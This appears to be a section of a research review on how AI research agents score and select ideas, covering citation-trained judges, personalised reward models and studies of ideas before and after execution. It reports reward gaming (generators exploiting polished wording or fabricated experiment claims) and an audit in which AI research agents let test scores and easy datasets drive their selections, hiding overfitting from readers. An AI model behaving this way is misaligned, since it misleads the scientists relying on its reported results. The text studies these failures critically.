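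The best argument for giving good forecasters more say is that judgments of worth often contain hidden forecasts. A chemist may value a molecule because it could lead to a family of drugs, and a geologist may value a rock because it could settle a dispute. Some experts are probably better than others at foreseeing such consequences. But an analyst can separate these forecasts from the value judgments and score them, as with forecasts of a research idea's impact. If the chemist gives the molecule a 30% chance of leading to a second drug, that estimate belongs in p and can later be checked against what happened. How much a second drug is worth compared with a cure for a rarer disease stays in v. For that judgment, the panel needs a reason other than forecasting skill to count one member's view more than another's.

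A system that chooses experiments can separate forecasts from values by taking its probabilities from the experts with the best forecasting records and its values from the people whose goals it is meant to serve. The forecasts then remain usable if the values change, and no one loses their say in the goals because they forecast badly.

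## Models trained to predict which research ideas scientists value

AI research agents use language models to propose research ideas, write and run the code to test them, and report the results. They produce ideas much faster than anyone can read them, so they need a score to decide which ones deserve the time and computing power. Researchers usually call the quality this score should measure "scientific taste". It combines how likely an idea is to succeed with what success would be worth, two judgments that the previous section separated.

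AI agents do not yet choose research ideas well by themselves. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of computing research with what researchers in those areas later published. The agents were better at finding the directions that people pursue than at turning them into concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts rated the proposals below real papers from 2026. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success, so a score that rewards good presentation would miss this weakness. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *SoundnessBench* that existing tests rarely check whether a language model can recognise an unworkable method before anyone pays for the experiment.

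### Citations as a preference signal

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, learn the score from citations, on the reasoning that researchers cite work they find worth building on. They define the impact of a paper p as

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where E[cₜ(p)] is the expected number of new citations in year t after publication. A model has good judgment, on this definition, if it can tell which of two papers has the higher I.

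Fields differ in how much they cite, and older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the researchers compared only papers from the same subfield and period. They kept a pair if the papers' citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, they would keep a pair with 20 and 12 citations but not one with 100 and 80. This gave 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, with 83% of the pairs in physics.

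The judge is a language model that reads the two papers' titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. In training, it judges each pair several times and earns 1 point for naming the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. The training method compares each answer's score with the average for that pair. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a value of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, and training makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely. If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from that pair.

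The trained judge then provides the reward for a second model, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. The second model writes several ideas for each paper, and the judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an idea that beats two of three others gets 0.67. Tong and colleagues call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from community feedback.

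The table shows the accuracy of the largest Qwen3 model in the study, with 30 billion parameters, before and after training. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

| Which paper has more … | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations (papers from 2025) | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
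| Support from peer reviewers | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Some of what the judge learned applies across fields. Training it only on computer science papers raised its accuracy on physics from 64% to 71%. Training also raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and published in the same quarter, and on pairs about closely related topics. The gains therefore can't come only from recognising the work of prominent groups or popular topics.

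Whether a model needs this training is less clear. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without it, and a difference of about one point on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance. Some of the largest gains are also misleading. The smallest model rose from 5% to 62%, but a score of 5% means it had been choosing mostly by position, so much of its improvement was learning to ignore the order of each pair.

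### Being cited and being valued

The peer-review test checks the judge against ratings from reviewers who read the papers. The researchers built it from submissions to a machine-learning conference on which the reviewers were confident and agreed with each other, and kept only the top and bottom 10% by rating. The typical pair was 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale. The result shows that the judge can tell admired papers from clearly rejected ones, but not whether it can make the much closer calls a scientist faces when choosing among several decent ideas.

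The definition of impact also covers all future years, but the labels count only the citations so far. Papers from 2025 had about seven to nineteen months to collect citations. An idea that takes ten years to catch on would be labeled low-impact, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

Citations also depend on how many people can use a result. A convenient dataset may collect thousands of citations, while an experiment that shows that a popular approach does not work may collect few, because the people who would have cited it move on. Matching papers by topic does not remove this difference. The judge also learns from the abstracts of finished papers, which report results. A proposal has no results, so a judge that has learned to favour impressive findings may favour proposals that predict them.

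Three language models, and no scientists, evaluated the idea generator. They preferred its ideas to those of the same model before training 81.5% of the time. When the researchers trained the generator using a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was 73%, so citation data accounted for the smaller part of the improvement. The generator could also have learned to write ideas that language models rate highly, a form of the over-optimisation seen with MolSkill.

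### One researcher's taste

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a separate score for each researcher rather than predicting a community's verdict. They collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models generate a total of 2,000 ideas in response. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it. Three language models rated the same ideas, and the team treated each model as another researcher with its own taste.

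For each rater, the team trained a reward model on 320 of the requests and tested it on the other 80. The figures below are the share of idea pairs that a reward model ranked in the same order as the PhD researcher did.

| Whose ratings trained the model | Accuracy for PhD 1 | Accuracy for PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
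| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

For each researcher, the reward model trained on their own ratings did best, but the one trained on the other researcher's ratings was only 2 to 5 points worse. Even that gap may be slightly overstated, because the team chose the final version of each model by its accuracy for its own rater on these same 80 requests. Reward models trained on language models' ratings did much worse, which is a reason for caution about using a general-purpose model in place of a scientist. However, those reward models also read a literature review that the other two did not, so the ratings may not explain the whole difference.

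Gu and colleagues then trained a small language model to generate ideas that score well. They expected it to find shortcuts, such as polished descriptions, repackaged literature and claims about experiments nobody has run. So before the reward model sees an idea, another language model rewrites it in plain language. Its instructions are to remove words like "revolutionary" and any unsupported certainty, but to leave the scientific content alone. Persuasive wording should then earn nothing. The full reward is

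R = taste − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

A separate language model assigns five quality penalties, each between 0 and 1, for misrepresenting earlier work, lack of novelty, impracticality, insignificance and incoherence. An idea's final score is its taste score minus the sum of these penalties. For example, an idea with a taste score of 1.5 and penalties totaling 1 scores 0.5. An idea with a taste score of 1.0 and penalties totaling 0.25 ranks higher because it scores 0.75.

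The taste score runs from −2 to 2 for the PhD researchers and from 0 to 7 for the language models, but the penalties from the generic quality checks are the same for both. A penalty of 1 is a quarter of the researchers' scale and a seventh of the models' scale, so the quality checks probably count for more, relative to personal taste, when the system serves a person. This is an instance of the range problem from decision analysis.

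In the human test, each PhD researcher compared ideas from their own generator with ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model several generations old, without knowing which was which. PhD 1 chose the personalised idea in 19 of 30 pairs and PhD 2 in 17 of 30, for a total of 36 out of 60. Coin flips would give at least that many about 8% of the time, so the evidence that people prefer these ideas is weak. The researchers did not compare ideas from their own generator with ideas from each other's, which would have tested the personalisation directly. Only the language models made that comparison, and each chose its own generator's ideas more often.

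The team removed one component at a time and had GPT-5.6 Terra compare each reduced version with the full system on 76 requests. The full system won 69 times against the version without the quality penalties, 51 times against the one without the taste score, and 45 times against the one without neutral rewriting. The quality penalties, a generic form of quality control, therefore mattered most. The benefit of neutral rewriting could be due to chance, and nobody checked how faithfully the rewrites preserved the ideas.

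### Fifteen comparisons and the benefit of hindsight

Few scientists will rate 2,000 ideas. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, ask for 15 pairwise comparisons. They can manage with so few because they separate an assessment that everyone shares from the part that differs between people. A language model scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. Researcher u then prefers proposal A to proposal B if

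Σ wᵤₖ (sₖ(A) − sₖ(B)) + rule adjustments > 0

where sₖ is the score on criterion k and wᵤₖ is the weight this researcher gives it. The rules cover preferences that no fixed weight can express, for example a researcher who values generality only in proposals with a detailed method. The weights start at values meant to represent researchers in general, and the 15 answers shift them. The software keeps a new rule only if it helps to predict answers that were left out when fitting it.

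Novelty and importance are easier to judge a few years later, when people know how the work turned out. Privileged hindsight distillation uses that knowledge in training only:

1. A "student" model scores old proposals using only what people could have known at the time.
2. The software compares these scores with reference scores that take later events into account, and collects the worst errors.
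3. A "teacher" model, which can see the eventual results, citations and discussion, works out what went wrong and revises the student's scoring instructions.
4. The software rejects any revision that gives away an outcome, and keeps the rest only if they improve scores on other proposals.

If the student gave a proposal a high novelty score because of unsupported claims, the teacher might add a requirement for evidence, but it is not allowed to add that this particular proposal later succeeded. Language models produce both the reference scores and the preferences used to set the starting weights, so the "population" behind those weights is not a real group of scientists.

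Seven quantum-algorithm researchers each supplied 15 comparisons to learn from and 10 to test on. The score was the share of test comparisons predicted correctly in both orders, weighted by how confident the researcher was. The system scored 0.69, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative and 0.48 for putting the 15 comparisons into a language model's prompt.

Most of this success came from the starting weights and rules, which scored 0.680 on their own. Adjusting the weights for each researcher gave 0.679, and adding personal rules gave 0.693. The full gain from personalisation was about one more correct prediction in 70 test comparisons. Feedback helped more in a run with a weaker language model, raising the score from 0.54 to 0.61. Fan and colleagues also describe two researchers who made opposite choices on the same pairs, and report that the full system predicted more of these conflicting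 choices than adjusted weights alone did. Researchers' preferences therefore do differ, but on average the system learned little about those differences from 15 answers.

The same study is rare in comparing citations with the preferences of individual scientists. When the team replaced its starting point with the judge trained by Tong and colleagues, then applied the same personal feedback, the score fell to 0.64. With a judge that assesses proposals against written criteria, it was 0.67. These gaps amount to two or three comparisons, so they are only weak evidence that citations are a poorer guide to what these seven people wanted.

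The team also tried the system with 20 researchers in several fields who were browsing proposals. When the system and a language model given the same history ranked a pair of proposals differently, the researchers engaged more with the system's choice in 68% of the pairs that weren't tied. Engagement included opening a proposal to read it, which is a much weaker sign of value than deciding to work on it.

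### How far experts agree about proposals

Any such model can be only as good as the judgments it learns from. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how far experts agree about research on AI safety, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Four of their ten experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, reported how confident they were, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair:

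| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement of 53% is close to chance, with a kappa of about 0.06. The formula from the MolSkill section implies that, at that level of agreement, no single scoring function could match more than about 62% of the experts' choices. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, only where someone felt sure afterwards, and that result is based on 65 comparisons.

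The benchmark therefore keeps only pairs on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. For the resulting 92 pairs, the estimated agreement with other researchers is 77%. The estimate often combines scores from two people who each rated only one of the proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

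The best of 19 language models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the scientists' preferences 60% of the time, and the worst managed 41%. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the best model was narrowly above chance. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question closely, despite instructions not to. When both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. When the proposals answered different questions, it scored 69% with the questions visible.

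The models also seem to weigh criteria differently from the experts. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their own judgments of importance (0.56 to 0.83) and hardly at all with their judgments of novelty. The experts' preferences correlated more with the models' judgments of novelty (0.36 to 0.51) than with their judgments of importance (at most 0.23), so the models may also have misjudged which problems matter.

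A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the raters or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The raters had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. An earlier trial suggests that careful selection is difficult too. The authors generated 40 proposals with a different system, picked the best two and entered them anonymously in a real competition for fellowship projects. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last.

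### Noise and differences in aims

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different beliefs about facts, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
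| Confusing text | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text and unclear instructions make up 28% of the total. They are noise because nobody would defend the resulting score after noticing the problem, and a model trained to reproduce those scores would only copy errors. Not knowing about earlier work accounts for another 9% and is also correctable. A community score is better in these cases because different people's mistakes tend to cancel out when there are enough judges.

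The 23% who differed over facts had a real disagreement, but not about aims. Whether a technique will work is a factual question, so a system should use the forecast of whoever has the best record on such predictions, even if the person it serves believes otherwise.

The remaining 21% weighed the criteria differently. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as the simplest first step, while the other found it unoriginal. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings. Averaging their scores would hide this difference, as pooling chemists' scores can, so individual scores lose less information here. The 21% figure is only approximate, because a language model both devised the categories and applied them.

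The benchmark filters for agreement, which removes much of the noise but probably also many differences in aims. A model that reached 77% on the 92 pairs would have learned what these researchers agree on when they are sure, but it might still not help choose between a simple first step and an original idea.

Rating 2,000 ideas for an individual score would take a researcher 200 hours at six minutes per idea, and after 15 comparisons the personal part of the score is mostly guesswork. The score also reflects that person's blind spots, including a habit of dismissing unfamiliar work. A community score may instead penalise ideas that nobody in the community has thought of, though this seems to have done little harm so far. In the expert review for *IdeaTaste*, the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were mostly weak ideas rather than missed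 opportunities.

None of these three studies of individual researchers appears to report how consistently the researchers repeat their own judgments. When a model predicts 77% of PhD 1's preferences, the other 23% may therefore reflect stable preferences that the model missed or inconsistency in PhD 1's own choices.

### Selection by test score

The scores described so far rank ideas before anyone tries them. AI research agents also score their experiments after running them, to decide which to develop further or report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) audited this step in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

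Machine-learning researchers fit a method on training data, compare versions on validation data and keep the test data for one final check. If they choose between methods by their test scores, the best score tends to overstate the chosen method's accuracy. For example, if five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and a researcher tries each on 1,000 test examples, the best score will be about 71.7% on average through luck alone.

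The auditors took 20 research projects, each with five candidate experiments ranked from best to worst on every measure. They recorded which candidate each system's scoring mechanism selected. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and repeated the selection. A mechanism that ignored test scores would make the same choices both times. Each column below covers 200 trials.

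| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test performance influenced both systems' choices, and The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate almost half of the time. In the terms used for the chemists, test performance was a revealed criterion that no scientist had asked for. It affected the choice because the scoring mechanism had access to it, and the simplest remedy is to withhold test results until the selection is final. The audit used language models from 2025, so newer systems may behave differently, but even a better model could still base its choice on test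 results if they are among its inputs.

Showing the AI Scientist v2 other people's results also affected its choices. It had to pick four of 20 datasets on which to evaluate a method. Easy datasets made up 18% of its choices when it saw only their names, and 47% when it also saw the best existing score on each. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four datasets on the list.

Readers of the finished papers would have had trouble noticing any of this. Luo and colleagues gave a language model examples with and without four kinds of fault, including selection by test score. It classified 51% of them correctly from the paper alone, no better than guessing, and 74% when it also had the code and the logs of every step. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound examples. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for any research an AI system does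 by itself.

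## Research ideas judged before and after they were carried out

Models of scientific taste learn from what people think of an idea, often before anyone has tried it. Later judgment, the last of the three tests of a scoring function, is hard to apply to these models because somebody has to do the research first. A group at Stanford University had experts rate ideas from people and from a language model, paid other researchers to carry out some of the ideas, and had reviewers score the results.

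### The first ratings

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. Every idea had to propose a new way of prompting a language model, so that someone could later test the idea with little computing power.

For each human idea, a program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, supplied one on the same topic. The program wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked the distinct ones to find the best. The first author picked a third group of ideas by hand from the program's output.

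All proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small trial, experts could then tell AI ideas from human ones only half of the time, no better than guessing. Two to four reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 on five scales. The average scores were:

| Scale | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
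| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on novelty, and the difference was statistically significant whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas' lead in excitement was less robust. The 49 human writers probably didn't submit their best ideas, since 37 of them came up with theirs on the spot. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

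### How far the reviewers agreed

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half agreed. The other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Among submissions to machine-learning conferences, they put the comparable figure at 71.9% for ICLR 2024 and 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021.

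Agreement is modest even between conference committees. NeurIPS has twice sent some submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that in 2021 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23.0% of these papers. Committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%, so kappa was roughly 0.35. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits the 2014 experiment, in which only about half of the papers accepted by one committee were also accepted by the other. At the conference's usual acceptance rate, that also gives a kappa of roughly 0.35.

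Si and colleagues think reviewers agreed less about ideas than about conference papers because they had no experimental results to look at. That may be right, but having fewer reviewers could also account for part of the difference. Their study compared the two halves of each idea's reviewers, and each half was only one or two people, while a conference committee pools several reviews.

*Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reanalysed the novelty ratings and found that two reviewers of the same idea differed by 1.8 points on average, more than twice the AI ideas' lead over the human ideas. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa that works for numerical ratings, was about 0.25. Averages over 49 ideas can still be reliable when individual ratings are this noisy, so the comparison between human and AI ideas stands, but one reviewer's score for an idea is a poor predictor of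 another's.

### After a hundred hours of work

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one of these ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from AI. The researchers chose their preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics without being told its source. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote up their results in short papers. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

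| Scale | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after | Extra fall for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

When the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four scales. The AI ideas had led on every scale beforehand and trailed on every scale afterward. The evidence that they lost their lead is stronger than the evidence that they fell behind. If each idea counts once, none of the later differences between human and AI ideas is statistically significant. The human ideas are significantly ahead on every scale except novelty only if all reviews are treated as independent, and reviews of the same project are not.

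There was little sign that the individual ideas with the highest first scores did best later. The correlation between first and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas, it was −0.32. These figures are very imprecise because there were so few projects, and the true correlation for the AI ideas' overall scores could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.3.

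Noise in the first ratings would weaken the correlations even if reviewers forecast well on average. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.25, as it does for novelty, the average of two or three has a reliability of 0.4 to 0.5. That average should correlate at no more than about 0.7 (the square root of 0.5) with even a perfect measure of the outcome. The observed correlations are far below that limit.

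### What reviewers learned from the results

Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that the AI idea "Adaptive Confidence-Guided Prompting" would be exciting enough to publish if it brought significant improvements. Another wrote that the outcome of "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" was "pretty hard to predict" and that there might be no paper if the method failed.

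After the ideas were carried out, nearly all the reviewers discussed the measured performance. One gave "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low overall score because it did little better than simply prompting the model to show empathy. The experiments also led reviewers to raise problems they had rarely mentioned before. They criticised "Temporal Bias Decay Simulation" for using different metrics from earlier work, "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting" for comparing itself with only the simplest alternatives, and "Adaptive Contextual Pruning" for the amount of computation it required.

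Reviewers seem to have cared about effectiveness equally in both studies. Its correlation with the overall score was 0.64 in the first, when they had to predict it, and 0.65 in the second, when they could read the results. The error was therefore more likely in their forecasts of success than in how much they valued it. By contrast, reviewers in the first study estimated feasibility but gave it almost no weight in their overall scores.

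### Other explanations for the fall

The people who carried out the ideas made about three changes per idea, for both human and AI ideas, all of them to experimental details. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original proposal (6.5 and 6.4 out of 10) and for code quality. This suggests that any damage done in carrying out the ideas was similar in both groups.

One kind of change affected only AI ideas. Six of them called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced the judges with automatic scoring to save time and money. A first-round reviewer had said the native speakers could be a major contribution of one idea, and a later reviewer criticised their absence. Excluding these six ideas makes the AI ideas' average fall slightly larger, so the substitutions do not explain the fall.

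Differences in effort are harder to rule out. Researchers spent 113 hours on the average human idea and 94 on the average AI idea. Stopping earlier may have caused an idea to fail, or may have been a response to its failure. The choice of executor can also make a large difference. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), which had AI models carry out research ideas, Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 84% of its own ideas on one task, while OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 42% of the same ideas. Also, 23 of the 66 people who started work in the Stanford study did not finish. All but one gave personal reasons, but a disappointing idea may have made it easier to quit.

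The human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, whereas a stricter second panel would have lowered the scores of both groups. The panel may have been stricter about overall quality, where the human ideas lost 0.63 points, but the AI ideas lost 1.35 points more than that.

Scores can also change just because people rate something again. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate the same idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, with no new results in between. Individual ratings changed a good deal, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 means identical ratings. But the average rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance, so rating an idea again does not normally lower its score by two points.

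Regression to the mean is a more serious possibility. If the 24 AI ideas had lucky first scores, their later scores would tend to fall even if the ideas were no worse than the rest. In the first study, all 49 AI ideas averaged 5.48 for expected effectiveness, while the ones that researchers later carried out averaged 6.00. The executed human ideas averaged 4.83, against 5.10 for all human ideas. If the first scores contained no information about individual ideas, luck would account for 0.52 + 0.27 = 0.79 points of the AI ideas' extra fall of 1.83. The same calculation gives 0.11 of 1.04 for novelty, 0.63 of 1.84 for excitement and 0.65 of 1.35 for the overall score. Regression could therefore explain up to about half of the extra fall, depending on the scale.

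The AI ideas may also have benefited at first from longer proposals, which averaged 1,186 words, compared with 902 for the human ideas. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts who compared proposals from similarly rated AI systems preferred the longer one 53% to 59% of the time. This small advantage would have disappeared once people wrote up every project as a short paper.

### Comparing ideas with later papers

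Waiting to see what other researchers publish is cheaper than carrying out ideas. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had the language model Llama 3.3 write 200 ideas using only literature from before June 2023, then looked for similar work among 27,589 AI papers from the following 30 months. Half of the ideas started from an existing paper and related literature, and half from only the name of a topic. Each later paper p received an impact score of

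h(p) = 0.6 × ĉ(p) + 0.4 × v(p)

where ĉ is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea's score is the highest h among the papers that closely resemble it, or 0 if there are none.

The study used another language model as the judge, so it does not test experts. The judge rated the two groups of ideas almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but the ideas based on literature had an average impact score of 0.297, compared with 0.119 for the other group. Among the ideas based on literature, the judge's novelty ratings correlated with impact at −0.29 and its feasibility ratings at +0.25. Its overall ratings were nearly unrelated to impact. For example, it gave 8 out of 10 to a broad proposal to apply game theory to AI alignment, but the proposal resembled none of the later papers closely enough to count as a match.

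Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. Part of this result comes from the formula, which gives 0 to an idea unlike anything published, however good it is. Citations also have little effect on the score. The median literature-based idea scored 0.403, almost certainly 0.4 for a conference and 0.003 for citations. Literature-based ideas had more chances of matching a conference paper, because they matched nine papers on average and the others about three.

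The model's training data may also have included some of the answers, since it ran to December 2023, six months past the cut-off for the literature. One of the study's successes was an idea that resembled IP-Adapter, a much-cited image-generation method released in August 2023.

Vagueness may still mislead judges in the way Jiang describes. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) reports that the system with the lowest quality score in its comparison had the highest novelty score. That system's ideas were so vague that the judges, again language models, found no precise earlier work to compare them with. Reviewers in the first Stanford study also complained that some AI ideas were vague, and one found an idea too general to assess.

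### Newer models and other fields

No published study appears to have repeated the whole Stanford design with newer models. The blinded review in *IdeaTaste* covers only the first half of that design. Its 11 reviewers scored 96 proposals from six models and 96 papers from 2026. For expected success, the proposals averaged 50 out of 100 and the papers averaged 71. For overall quality, the proposals averaged 39 and the papers averaged 49.

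These scores reverse the 2024 result, but the reviewers were comparing AI proposals with research that people had chosen to complete and publish, whereas most of the human ideas in the Stanford study were improvised. The blinding was also weaker, since reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-generated. Any prejudice against AI work could have lowered the proposals' scores.

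First judgments may differ outside computer science. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected ratings of AI-written hypotheses from 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. These scientists favoured probable, familiar hypotheses over novel ones, whereas the Stanford reviewers' overall scores rose with novelty. Nobody tested the hypotheses for the study, so it can't show whether this caution led to better choices. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) separates the quality of ideas from the quality of their execution, but trained models graded the ideas from short summaries, so it does not test experts' first judgments either.

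### Selecting ideas by predicted score

A system that perfectly predicted experts' first overall scores would rank the average AI idea in the Stanford study above the average human idea, by 5.4 to 4.6. After the experiments, the AI ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The system would therefore repeat the experts' error, and a more accurate model of their first impressions would not remove it. Bao and colleagues trained a model that predicted scientists' preferences better than the scientists agreed with each other, but they had no later outcomes to test whether those preferences were right.

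Because the error depends on who wrote the idea, a designer could correct for it by subtracting 2.0 points from AI ideas and 0.6 from human ones, which would put the two averages in the right order. But the correction is based on only 24 AI ideas, all about prompting and all from a 2024 model, and could be badly wrong for a newer model or another field.

It would also not help an AI research agent that chooses only among its own ideas, because every idea would lose the same two points. Selecting by score helps such an agent only if, among its own ideas, the scores given before they are carried out predict the scores given afterward. If that correlation were 0.3, near the top of the plausible range, the highest-rated of 24 ideas would end up about 0.6 standard deviations above the average. If it were zero, picking at random would work just as well.

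The Stanford program selected its ideas by predicted approval, ranking them with a language model that the researchers chose because it could tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones 71% of the time. The human writers submitted one idea each. Some of the drop in the AI ideas' scores may therefore come from selecting ideas that look good to reviewers, rather than from AI having written them. To test this, researchers would have to carry out a random sample of the program's ideas alongside its top-ranked ones.

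Collecting fresh ratings would not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match scientists' first ratings, then used it to select new ideas. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but the scientists' ratings of the unchanged idea had also risen, by 0.44 points. There was therefore no clear gain, though the uncertainty leaves room for a modest real improvement.

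Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of past experiments to predict whether an idea will work. Such a model could replace the forecast of effectiveness, which was the part of the judgment made before the ideas were carried out that failed most clearly in their study. Scientists would still have to judge how valuable a working method would be.
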